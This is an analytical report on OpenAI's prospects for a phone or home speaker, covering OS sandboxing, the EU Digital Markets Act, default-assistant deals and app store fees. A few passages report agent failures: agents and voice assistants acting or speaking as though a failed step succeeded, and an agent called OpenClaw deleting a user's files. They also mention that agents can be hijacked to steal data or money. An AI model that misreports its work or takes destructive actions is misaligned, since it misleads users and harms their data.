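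An agent in the cloud cannot reach everything its owner can. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that his Dot could not access the files and apps on his Mac until he gave it permission. It could then connect to only one Mac at a time, and use it only while the ChatGPT app was open there. Phones restrict what one app can do inside another much more tightly than Macs do. Some online services also prohibit agents. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

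Computing capacity may be another constraint. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered Dots to Pro, Business and Enterprise users, with one Dot each. Voorhees left the launch event thinking OpenAI was being careful not to run out of servers. Meta released Muse to a much wider public, free for most uses, and said Muse would soon come to its glasses. To sell ordinary households a speaker built around Dots, OpenAI will have to offer Dots just as widely.

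### Where requests go wrong

Background noise used to disrupt ChatGPT's turn detector, which could mistake a passing sound for the end of a turn. OpenAI says GPT-Live is better at following its user's voice through traffic and nearby conversations. Telling whom a person is talking to is harder. If the cook turns to a child and says "no, the blue one," the assistant should neither answer nor change the booking. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) includes such scenarios and checks whether a model can resume the conversation properly afterwards. Agora noticed that GPT-Live still misjudged who was being spoken to. This mistake is likely to be much more common on a kitchen speaker than on a phone, which usually has one person talking into it. The device would also have to identify which member of the household was asking before it opened anyone's email.

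A poor connection disrupts a conversation before it fails completely. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026) describes the effects as "awkward pauses, clipped interruptions, or delayed barge-in." WebRTC drops late audio packets to keep the conversation moving. In a comment that Willison reposted in May 2026, the engineer Luke Curley objected that this gives the model a damaged request, and said he would rather wait an extra 200 milliseconds for an accurate one. His objection is strongest for a request like the cook's, where one lost word could change the day of the visit. In casual conversation, the assistant can ask again. If the connection drops altogether, the speaker can do only what its own hardware can compute. An agent that already has its instructions can keep working in the cloud, but it must find another way to reach the cook for approval.

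The most serious failures are wrong actions. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so it falls well short of completing every task. In Microsoft's tests, 79.9% of agents' failures involved tool use. Agents hit an error or found nothing and did not recover, and sometimes they carried on as though the action had worked. Artificial Analysis observed the same problem in speech, where some assistants sounded as if they had finished a task when the last step had failed. A laptop user might notice that no confirmation had appeared, but the cook, using a screenless speaker, might not find out until the plumber didn't come on Thursday.

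Muse keeps a full record of its actions, and owners can open a Dot's computer to watch it work, but both need a screen. The other safeguard is to ask before acting. Meta's executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small step start approving without thinking, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. Agents can make serious mistakes. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, reported that OpenClaw, another agent, had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Approval also takes longer by voice. A speaker would have to read out the plumber's name, the price and the time before the cook could sensibly say yes, and a cook with a pan on the stove may say yes before it has finished.

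## What a phone's operating system lets an AI app do

iOS and Android run each app in a sandbox, which separates it from other apps' data and from hardware such as the microphone. Users can open parts of the sandbox by granting permissions. Other parts they cannot open, because Apple or Google keeps those functions for its own software. A game or a banking app loses little by this, but an assistant that is supposed to be available at any moment needs several of the functions that the platform owners hold back. The strength of Kuo's case for an OpenAI phone depends on how much these restrictions matter.

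### Buttons, wake words and the microphone

Holding down an iPhone's side button opens Siri. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Lets iPhone Users in Japan Replace Siri With Third-Party Assistants* (2025), users could not change this in November 2025, but Apple was about to make an exception for Japan, where a law on competition in smartphone software took full effect that December. Users in Japan can choose another voice assistant for the button if its developer has added support. According to Apple's *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*, the option works only on iPhones in Japan, and the app needs an entitlement, a right that Apple ties to an individual app.

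Outside Japan, the closest substitute is the Action button, a separate button on recent iPhones that can open outside voice assistants, according to heise's *Apple's Siri can be replaced*. Opening an app is clumsier than summoning Siri, though. In *iOS 26.2*, the developer Tsai suspected that even in Japan an outside assistant would start recording only after its app had launched, so people could not press the button and speak at once. The launch would also take them out of the app they had been using.

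Wake words are more restricted than buttons. Apple does not let outside apps use the low-power detector that listens for "Hey Siri," and Google does not let them use the one for "Hey Google," according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. On both systems, an outside assistant cannot listen all day for its wake word. If the user starts a conversation, the assistant can keep listening after the user switches to another app, and the phone shows that the microphone is on.

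Android users can replace Gemini as the default assistant, and the replacement opens from some of the same buttons. But a long press on the home button or navigation handle still opens Google's Circle to Search.

### The screen, messages and other apps

Both systems let people share their screen with an outside assistant, but users have to start each session themselves. The assistant can therefore help only with what it is shown, such as a form. Google's Magic Cue can offer help without being shown anything, because it has continuous access to what is happening on the phone. In an example the Commission describes, someone's partner texts to ask about a flight, and the phone brings up the flight number from an email without being asked.

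No third-party app on an iPhone can read the owner's texts or other apps' notifications. Android lets an app read notifications if the user grants permission, but a notification usually contains only the newest lines of a conversation. Google Play allows few apps to read text messages directly.

The most valuable thing an operating system can let an AI agent do is act inside other apps, and Android has two ways of allowing this. With App Functions, an app's developer lists tasks that the assistant can call directly, such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting." With Computer Control, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and uses it as a person would, while the owner uses the phone for something else. It could open a shopping list in one app, then order each item in the supermarket's app. Computer Control requires no work from the supermarket, so it is useful with far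 more apps, but it is also more likely to break when an app's layout changes. Google currently reserves it for its own services.

On an iPhone, a third-party assistant can open another app or run a shortcut the user has set up, but it cannot press buttons in other apps. Apple was planning to let rival assistants work through Siri in iOS 27, according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026). That would let users send them questions through Siri, but would not by itself give them Siri's access to the phone.

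The table sets out the usual position in December 2026, leaving aside the changes that the European Union has ordered.

| Function | Outside app on an iPhone | Outside app on Android | Siri or Gemini on its own system | A company's own device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening from a button | Action button; side button only in Japan | Some buttons, if it is the default assistant | Yes | Any button |
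| Opening from a wake word | No | No | Yes, even with the screen off | Any word |
| Listening in the background | After the user starts a conversation | After the user starts a conversation | Yes, for the wake word | Yes, within the limits of battery and privacy law |
| Seeing the screen | When the user shares it | When the user shares it | Yes | Its own screen, but not the phone's |
| Messages and notifications | No | Notifications, with permission; texts for few apps | Yes | Those that arrive on the device |
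| Acting inside other apps | Opens them or runs shortcuts | Opens them, with little control | Yes, most fully with Gemini | Any app that developers bring to it |
| Pairing with an accessory | Bluetooth, usually with a companion app | Bluetooth and Google's Fast Pair | Closest with the company's own accessories | Closest with the company's own accessories |

For OpenAI, the meaning of the last column depends on the product. A speaker could respond to any wake word OpenAI chose and still have no access to the user's phone. A phone would give OpenAI every function in the table, but only with the apps that developers were willing to offer on it. A bank or an airline could also refuse to let an agent operate its app, as Resy refuses agents on its booking service.

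### The Digital Markets Act

Regulators could give OpenAI much of this access on phones people already own. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers," very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give outside companies free access to the same hardware and software features of its operating system that its own products use. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the system's integrity. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* puts the maximum fine for breaking the DMA at 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

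On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued a specification decision applying Article 6(7) to AI assistants on Android. Such a decision spells out how a company must comply and is legally binding, but carries no fine itself. In *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission argues that restricted access makes outside assistants less attractive to the 60% of EU users who have an Android device.

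The decision covers 11 features, including nearly every function in the table. Outside assistants will be able to respond to their own wake words while the screen is off, use live data from the microphone, camera and screen, and operate other apps through App Functions and Computer Control. They will also be able to run models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's. The user has to consent, but does not have to make the assistant the default. Google must also make these features work on other manufacturers' Android phones.

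Google must deliver most of it with Android 18, by August 1, 2027. It has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Until then, a person might have to choose between using "Hey Google" and a wake word for ChatGPT.

Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use five of the features: data that apps store on the phone, awareness of the user's context, and the three ways of acting on apps and system settings. Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications by May 1, 2027, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Google cannot add commercial conditions.

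Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, objects that these are the features a rival assistant needs most, since they let it perceive what is happening and act. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies. Google can suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of harmful practices, but the decision does not say how strong the evidence must be. Some standards, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks," are hard to test objectively. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose which outside companies benefit.

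The analysis suggests that the Commission probably considers agents riskier than the headphones and watches at issue in the Apple decision. That distinction seems fair, because a hijacked agent could empty a bank account, while a badly designed watch might mishandle a notification. But the analysis is right that the process gives Google some power over its competitors. OpenAI is better placed to deal with this than a startup, because it has a large security staff and a billion users who could complain on its behalf.

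The decision could also affect an OpenAI phone. Manufacturers may customize Google's Android and choose the default apps, but their changes must not stop outside assistants from using the 11 features. If OpenAI sold a phone with Google's Android in the EU, it would probably have to let Gemini and Claude use those features. OpenAI would avoid this requirement if it used its own operating system, at least until that system had enough users for the Commission to designate OpenAI as a gatekeeper.

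### Siri AI and European iPhones

Apple has responded to the same article of the DMA by withholding Siri AI, its rebuilt version of Siri, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. It announced the decision on June 8, 2026, when it introduced the assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that, under the regulators' "extreme interpretation," Apple would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched there. Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which outside assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to phase this in over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

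According to the Commission, Apple asked for an 18-month exemption from the law. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said this would have denied every agent except Siri AI an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Apple's account and the Commission's may describe the same offer, in which Siri AI would have launched immediately and its rivals would have gained equal access in stages. Such an arrangement would have given Apple a head start.

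Apple's security concern is reasonable. Researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos, and an agent that can read messages and spend money is an obvious target. But Siri AI is also an AI system with access to private data, so the concern alone does not justify giving it that access while making others wait. Apple is releasing Siri AI on Macs in the EU. It does not have to share the features on the Mac, because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not macOS.

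The DMA can require equal access to a feature, but it cannot make Apple release one. European iPhone owners currently have neither Siri AI nor an outside assistant with comparable access. Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the problem on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August the Commission expected discussions to continue, and Apple had given no date for launching Siri AI in Europe.

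OpenAI, like Apple, has left Europe out of a launch. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the EU, Britain and Switzerland did not initially get Record & Replay, which lets someone demonstrate a task on a Mac for an agent to repeat. The DMA doesn't apply in the United States, so Apple can offer Siri AI there without giving rival AI apps the same access. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to build a phone for Americans than for Europeans.

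### Access through accounts and computers

Much of what an assistant needs is also stored outside the phone. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI released plugins that connect ChatGPT to iCloud Mail and Calendar. Hall (2026), in *iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins now work with ChatGPT*, called this "a welcome change." MacRumors reports that ChatGPT can search and send email, look up contacts, and add or move events. The plugins work on the web, on computers and on iPhones with every ChatGPT plan, according to Levytam (2026), in *ChatGPT Adds iCloud Mail and Calendar Support*.

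To connect iCloud Mail and Calendar to ChatGPT, a user needs an app-specific password, as Hesse (2026) explains in *OpenAI verbindet ChatGPT mit iCloud Mail und Kalender*. This separate password gives an outside program access to an Apple account without revealing the main password. ChatGPT can then get the data from Apple's servers, so the iPhone's sandbox does not apply. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* describes similar connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack.

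These connections give ChatGPT access to mail and calendars on the phones people already have, which makes an OpenAI phone less necessary. An OpenAI speaker could use the same connections, which would make it more useful. Apple and Google still control the accounts and could tighten the terms. But many ordinary mail programs depend on the same kind of access, so cutting it off would also annoy many people who have never used ChatGPT.

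Since August 20, ChatGPT's Mac app has been able to search a person's iMessages and other texts, draft replies and send them, which an outside agent cannot do on an iPhone. By default the app asks before sending, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). The feature works through Apple's Messages app on the computer and is available only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, which carry out longer tasks, not in ordinary chats (iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026)). ChatGPT's computer-use feature can also take control of a Mac or Windows PC, according to Thurrott.

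Agents such as Dots and Muse add a third route, a browser in the cloud, which does not depend on the phone's operating system. Together these routes cover a large part of a typical person's errands, but not what exists mainly on the phone: iMessages if the owner has no Mac, notifications as they arrive, the owner's location, and services that exist only as apps. An agent that mostly handles email and web bookings can work without these, but one meant to notice things and offer help unprompted, as OpenAI's speaker reportedly would, needs them more.

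### What a new device starts without

A new OpenAI device would also start without its owner's data and apps. People who replace one iPhone with another can transfer years of messages, photos and apps in an evening. If they switched to an OpenAI phone, they would have to move them between two companies' systems, and they would lose iMessage, which Apple offers only on its own devices. The DMA gives people in the EU a right to transfer some data from gatekeepers. For example, they can let another company fetch their Google search history for up to 180 days at a time, but that data would not replace an app that the new phone cannot run.

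A speaker avoids this problem because its owner keeps the phone, but it will probably depend on the phone in other ways. A speaker without a screen has nowhere to type a Wi-Fi password or sign in to an account. OpenAI has not explained how people would set up its device, but such devices usually use a companion app, which iOS and Android would restrict like any other. Even on the Apple Watch, Siri AI needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI, so Europeans cannot use it on their watches either.

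Selling a device that pairs with an iPhone may give a company more access to the phone than an app alone would. The iPhone has long sent notifications to other manufacturers' watches, but it does not let outside apps read them. The Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which covers nine features for connected devices, requires easier pairing and faster data connections. It also lets people see pictures in notifications on a non-Apple watch and reply from it. Apple began opening its quick pairing to other companies' wearables in the EU with iOS 26.3, according to *Apple Blocks Siri AI in EU on iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*, a summary on the aggregator Feedbagel. If that is limited to wearables, it would help OpenAI's possible glasses or earbuds but not a speaker. Notifications would be especially useful to an agent because a friend's reply or a gate change often appears there first.

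### Moving a dinner by voice

Suppose someone has planned dinner with two friends for Thursday at seven. The event is in their iCloud calendar, the three discussed it in an iMessage group, and the restaurant took the booking on its website. On Wednesday evening, the organizer wants to tell an AI app, "Move tomorrow's dinner to Friday, if the others can make it."

With the ChatGPT app on an iPhone, the user presses the Action button, waits for the app to open and makes the request. ChatGPT finds the event and checks that Friday is free, but it cannot read the group chat, where one friend has already mentioned being away until Friday afternoon. It can draft a message, but the user has to send it. The friends reply in Messages, which ChatGPT cannot read. The user has to return to the app and report that everyone agrees before an agent can change the booking on the restaurant's website, if the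 restaurant allows it, and move the event in the calendar.

A Mac would solve most of this. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts for its Messages plugin asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and reply to someone with free times for dinner. On a Mac, the agent could read the group chat, write a message to the friends and send it after the user approved. But the user would have to be at the computer, or at least have left it running with the app open.

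If OpenAI's speaker works as Bloomberg describes, it would make the task easier to start, because the user could make the request from across the room. The speaker could reach the calendar and the restaurant through the same accounts and cloud browser as the app, but it would have the same trouble with the group chat. Bloomberg says the speaker would respond to messages, but the reports do not explain how it would get iMessages from an iPhone. If it could not, the owner would still have to do the most tedious part of the job, which is picking up the phone and texting two people.

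On an OpenAI phone, an agent could read the conversation, send the message, detect the replies and finish the task with a single approval, but only for conversations that took place on that phone. The iMessage group would remain on the old iPhone, and the friends would have to start a new one by ordinary text or in another app. This is a small nuisance for one dinner, but a buyer would face it with every group they belong to.

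Gemini already has the access it would need to do all of this on an Android phone if the group chat is in Google Messages. In the EU, ChatGPT could have nearly the same access by August 2027 if it passes certification. According to Cailian Press, OpenAI's own phone might go on sale several months after that at the earliest.

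## Who chooses the assistant: defaults, licensing deals and store fees

Permissions determine what an assistant can do on a phone, but people also have to choose it. The platform owner decides which assistant opens first, which model produces its answers and how easily someone can switch to another. It can change any of this with a software update or a new contract. Apple has made two such changes since 2024, first bringing ChatGPT into Siri and then rebuilding Siri on a model from Google.

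### ChatGPT's place in Siri

Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, and the feature reached iPhones that December. Siri stayed the default assistant. When it identified a question that ChatGPT could answer better, it asked the user's permission to send the question on. Users did not need a ChatGPT account, but subscribers could link theirs.

The press reported at the time that neither Apple nor OpenAI was paying the other. Apple got a stronger model than its own, and OpenAI got exposure on iPhones and a chance to sell subscriptions. OpenAI covered the inference costs for users who paid it nothing. It also learned little about them, because Apple hid their IP addresses and OpenAI agreed not to store their requests.

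This was a weak position for a model developer because Apple controlled which questions went to ChatGPT. Any improvement in Siri would reduce the number of those questions without Apple having to cancel anything.

### Apple turns to Gemini

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year agreement to base the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and Apple's other AI features, on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for these models. The models run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers for requests that a device cannot handle.

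Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026) summarizes earlier reports that Apple would pay Google around $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini. Apple declined to disclose the terms, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026), so the figure rests on press reports. If it is right, Apple is getting its model cheaply, at 40 cents a year for each of the 2.5 billion Apple devices the company said in January were in use, though many of those are too old to run the new Siri.

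Court records show that Google paid Apple far more, about $20 billion in 2022, to be the default search engine in the Safari browser on the same devices. Google could afford that because people search under Google's name and each search may bring it advertising revenue. With Gemini in Siri, people see Apple's brand, and Google earns only the license fee. The two prices suggest that a platform owner can charge much more for access to its users than a model developer can charge for a model.

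The license also leaves Apple free to change suppliers later. Siri users have no reason to notice which company trained the model, so Apple could replace Gemini when the contract ends without making them learn a new assistant.

Engadget mentions reports that Apple was considering both OpenAI and Anthropic before Google emerged as a possible partner. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times in January that the company had consciously decided not to become Apple's supplier and would concentrate on its own device. Companies often say this kind of thing after losing a contract, but the explanation is plausible because supplying Siri would have strengthened ChatGPT's main rival on the iPhone in return for about $1 billion a year.

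### What iOS 27 offers to outside assistants

Apple kept ChatGPT when it released the new Siri. The Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri, but users can quickly switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). The arrangement has continued since Apple filed its trade-secrets lawsuit against OpenAI on July 10 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

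Pritchard's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) pointed out that the reported option to bring other chatbots into Siri was missing from Apple's developer conference in June. Three months later, a researcher known as "pdfu" found signs of it in the software, a mechanism called Model Delegation in parts of iOS 27 that Apple reserves for its own use. It lets Claude, Anthropic's assistant, appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes a settings page where users could choose the model behind Siri's writing tools and image generation.

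Hidden code shows that Apple has built something, though companies sometimes abandon features at this stage. If Apple releases this one, Anthropic will gain more than OpenAI. ChatGPT would go from being the only outside assistant in Siri to one of several, and Apple would still decide which assistants to list and which to put first. Users outside Japan still couldn't assign the iPhone's side button to another assistant.

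### Paid defaults on Android phones

On Android, the phone's manufacturer also helps choose the assistant, and Google pays for its cooperation. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini on its phones. Samsung received a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of Gemini's advertising revenue. On the Galaxy S25, released that winter, holding down the side button opened Gemini instead of Samsung's own assistant, Bixby.

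Smaller companies have also made deals. Motorola preinstalled the AI search app Perplexity on phones in 2025, but a Perplexity executive testified that Motorola's obligations to Google kept it from making Perplexity the default assistant. In 2026, Samsung went further and gave Perplexity its own wake phrase, "Hey Plex," on the Galaxy S26, which Perplexity could not have gotten by publishing an ordinary Android app.

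Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified at the same hearings that OpenAI had not managed to get a deal with an Android manufacturer like the one it had with Apple.

This testimony came from the US government's search monopoly case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law by paying for exclusive default positions. His findings are some of the best evidence of how much defaults affect which search engine people use. About half of all US searches went through the positions Google had paid for. Microsoft's Bing handled about 80% of searches in the company's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only a small share of searches overall. Part of that difference may come from Edge users who prefer Microsoft's products, not from the default.

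Users do not always keep a default, however. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in its Firefox browser in the United States in 2014, many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017. People accept a default that is good enough. The old Siri was often not good enough to stop them from opening ChatGPT, but the new Siri, built on Gemini, may be.

Mehta set the remedies in September 2025 and extended them to AI. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but it may still pay for placement. In December 2025 he added that contracts making Google's search engine or AI app the default could last no more than a year. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

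Under these rules, Samsung can take Google's money and still preinstall ChatGPT, and OpenAI can bid for the default position every year. But OpenAI would be bidding against a company that spent $26.3 billion on search defaults in 2021. Even if OpenAI won, it would have to pay again the next year and might still lose the position. This makes the case for an OpenAI phone stronger than the case for an OpenAI speaker, since a speaker doesn't change the default assistant on its owner's phone.

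### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

Elon Musk's companies X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, they alleged that Apple's ChatGPT arrangement was exclusive and protected two monopolies. They put Apple's share of the US smartphone market at 65% and OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at 80%.

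The plaintiffs claim they lost data as well as customers, because Grok could not learn from the requests that iPhone users made through Siri. xAI says it asked Apple for its own integration and was refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). The complaint also accuses Apple of ranking rival chatbots lower in the App Store.

Apple and OpenAI replied that nothing in their agreement prevented Apple from adding other chatbots. Apple's later deal with Google partly supports them, since Apple was evidently free to put another company's model at the center of Siri. But an arrangement can be exclusive in practice without an exclusivity clause, and in the summer of 2026 ChatGPT was still the only chatbot that users could call up through Siri.

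The claim that the integration gave OpenAI its dominance is harder to believe, because ChatGPT was already the leading chatbot by a wide margin before it arrived in Siri. Altman said in early December 2024, just before the integration launched, that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. The integration may have helped it grow after that.

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in November 2025 but stressed that he was not ruling on its merits (Reuters' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025)). Ten months later, Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (2026)). OpenAI asked to see the settlement with Apple, but the court refused, ruling that the document was not relevant to the remaining case (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement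 Terms*).

A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also represents Epic Games in its fight against Apple's App Store rules, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Musk's companies want billions of dollars in damages over an arrangement that reportedly brought OpenAI no payment. Apple is out of the case, so a verdict is unlikely to change what Siri offers.

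The European Union's Digital Markets Act offers a more direct remedy, because virtual assistants are among the ten kinds of service it can regulate. If the European Commission designated Siri, Apple would have to show people a list of rival assistants and let them choose a default when they first used Siri. But the Commission has never designated an assistant, Constantin points out. European broadcasters asked it in March 2026 to designate assistants including Siri. In its April review of the law, the Commission saw no need for amendments to deal with AI.

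### What the app stores charge

Platform owners also take a share of the revenue when people subscribe to an assistant inside its app. Apple's standard store commission in the United States is 30%, falling to 15% after a subscriber's first year. In the EU, Apple cut the standard rate from 30% to 26% (The Irish Times' *Apple introduces App Store changes* (2026)).

The cut took effect on October 1, 2026, as part of simpler terms that Apple (2026) announced after talks with the Commission. The Commission had fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting how apps told people about cheaper offers elsewhere. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), the Commission welcomed the new terms but said it would monitor how Apple applied them.

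The table applies Apple's rates to a subscription of $20 a month, or $240 a year. The EU amounts are also in dollars, for comparison.

| How the subscriber pays | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| US, through Apple | 30%, $72 | 15%, $36 |
| US, on a website linked from the app | Nothing at present | Nothing at present |
| EU, through Apple | 26%, $62.40 | 15%, $36 |
| EU, in the app through another payment company | 20%, $48 | 10%, $24 |
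| EU, on a website linked from the app | 15%, $36 | 10%, $24 |
| EU, in an app from outside the App Store | 5%, $12 | 5%, $12 |
| On the web, without a link from the app | Nothing | Nothing |

The EU rate for links applies only to sales within seven days of a user tapping the link, according to Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*. A developer must keep its choice of payment methods for 12 months. If it offers Apple's payment system alongside others, it must show Apple's at least as prominently. It must also send Apple a monthly report of purchases, renewals and refunds made through the alternatives, which Apple can audit. OpenAI would therefore give sales figures to a competitor it is fighting in court.

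The US rule on links comes from Epic's lawsuit and may not last. In April 2025, a federal judge found that Apple had defied an earlier order and barred it from charging anything on purchases made through links to outside websites. That December, an appeals court ruled that Apple could collect some fee. In August 2026, the Supreme Court paused the dispute for about a day, and Apple then proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. Developers in certain Apple programs would pay 10% or 5% (iClarified's *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases* (2026)).

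Apple was still charging no fees on linked purchases in mid-November, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). The Supreme Court will hear arguments on January 11, 2027. Epic wants the justices to uphold Apple's punishment for evading the spirit of the original order. AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026) sides with Apple, arguing that the company obeyed the order's exact terms.

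Google has been lowering its fees too. In March 2026 it announced a 10% fee for subscriptions bought in Android apps in the United States and Europe, plus 5% if the developer uses Google's billing system.

### How much OpenAI could save

Apple's highest rate gives the most favorable estimate of what OpenAI could save by selling subscriptions on its own hardware:

30% × $20 × 12 months = $72 per subscriber per year.

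A million subscribers would save OpenAI $72 million a year, or $72 each. OpenAI paid almost $6.5 billion for io, so recovering that price would take about 90 million subscriber-years, such as 30 million people subscribing for three years each. That estimate excludes engineering and manufacturing costs.

The lower rate for long-standing subscribers makes the target harder to reach. Someone who stays for three years costs OpenAI $72 in the first year and $36 in each of the next two, an average of $48 a year. At that average, OpenAI would need 135 million subscriber-years.

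ChatGPT as a whole could reach these numbers. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026. If all of them paid through Apple at 30%, Apple's commission would be $3.6 billion a year, and saving it would pay for io in less than two years. But many subscribers pay on the web, where Apple takes nothing, and a new device would change how the rest pay only if they bought one. Even if OpenAI sold the 30 million phones that Kuo expects, and every buyer would otherwise have subscribed through Apple at the full rate, OpenAI would save $2.2 billion a year, a third of what it paid for io.

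In the United States, OpenAI can also avoid the commission by putting a link to its website in the iPhone app. It would pay a card processor perhaps 3%, or about $7 a year per subscriber, and some people would give up on the way to the website. But adding a link costs almost nothing, so avoiding the commission is a weak reason to build hardware, and would remain so even if the courts let Apple charge 15% on purchases made through the link.

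Protection against being replaced may be a better reason for OpenAI to make its own phone. A subscriber who pays through Apple still brings OpenAI $168 in the first year, before inference costs, but OpenAI loses that revenue if the subscriber cancels because the new Siri is good enough. Apple can cause that loss by improving Siri and keeping it on the side button, without raising a fee or breaking a contract. OpenAI cannot prevent this on an iPhone. On its own phone, it would choose the default assistant and could not lose the position to a higher bidder.

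But there is little evidence that people are leaving ChatGPT because of a default. It became the most popular chatbot while Siri and Google's assistants held nearly all the best positions on phones. The new Siri has been available for only a few months, and Europeans do not have it on their iPhones. OpenAI's device would guard against a loss of users that has not yet happened, and only among people who bought it.

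### The case for staying on other companies' phones

Apple charges developers $99 a year to publish apps, and Google charges $25 once. For those fees, OpenAI can offer ChatGPT to nearly everyone who owns a smartphone. Each additional user requires some computing but no new device, packaging or shipping. Users can try the app for free and delete it in a minute.

ChatGPT has grown faster than any hardware company could. OpenAI released it on the web in November 2022 and added an iPhone app in May 2023. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, 800 million by October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. It now has about a billion users.

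An app is also easier to improve and correct than a device. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Live in July 2026, people could use the new voice system on phones they already had. If it had gone wrong, OpenAI could have withdrawn it the same day. The owner of a speaker with a poor microphone would have to replace the speaker.

Staying on these phones leaves OpenAI exposed to decisions by Apple and Google. It has some protection, because removing such a popular app would anger many iPhone owners and invite lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The two companies are more likely to keep ChatGPT a tap or two further away than their own assistants, a slight disadvantage that has not stopped it from doing well so far.

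A successful device would not end this dependence. Altman has spoken of shipping 100 million units, which would cover a tenth of ChatGPT's present users at one device each. Kuo's figure of 30 million phones would cover 3%. OpenAI would still reach nearly everyone else through other companies' hardware and app stores.

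## Home speakers from Amazon, Google and Apple

In many homes, an OpenAI speaker would have to replace another speaker or sit beside one, though it would not have to replace anyone's phone. Amazon has sold speakers since 2014, Google since 2016 and Apple since 2018. All three now have new assistants, which they can add to some of the speakers people already own by changing the model in their data centers.

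Amazon said in February 2025 that it had sold more than 600 million Alexa devices. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, told TechCrunch in January 2026 that 97% of the devices Amazon had shipped could run Alexa+, its new assistant. That comes to about 580 million devices, though many must no longer be in use. If a third are still plugged in, Amazon can reach about 190 million with a software update, nearly twice the 100 million devices that Altman hopes to ship eventually.

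### How Alexa+ works

The original Alexa matched what people said to a fixed set of commands. Engineers defined an "intent," such as turning something off, and the software identified the details, such as which lamp. Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses large language models to interpret requests and choose actions. Someone can say that the kitchen is too bright without remembering what they named the light.

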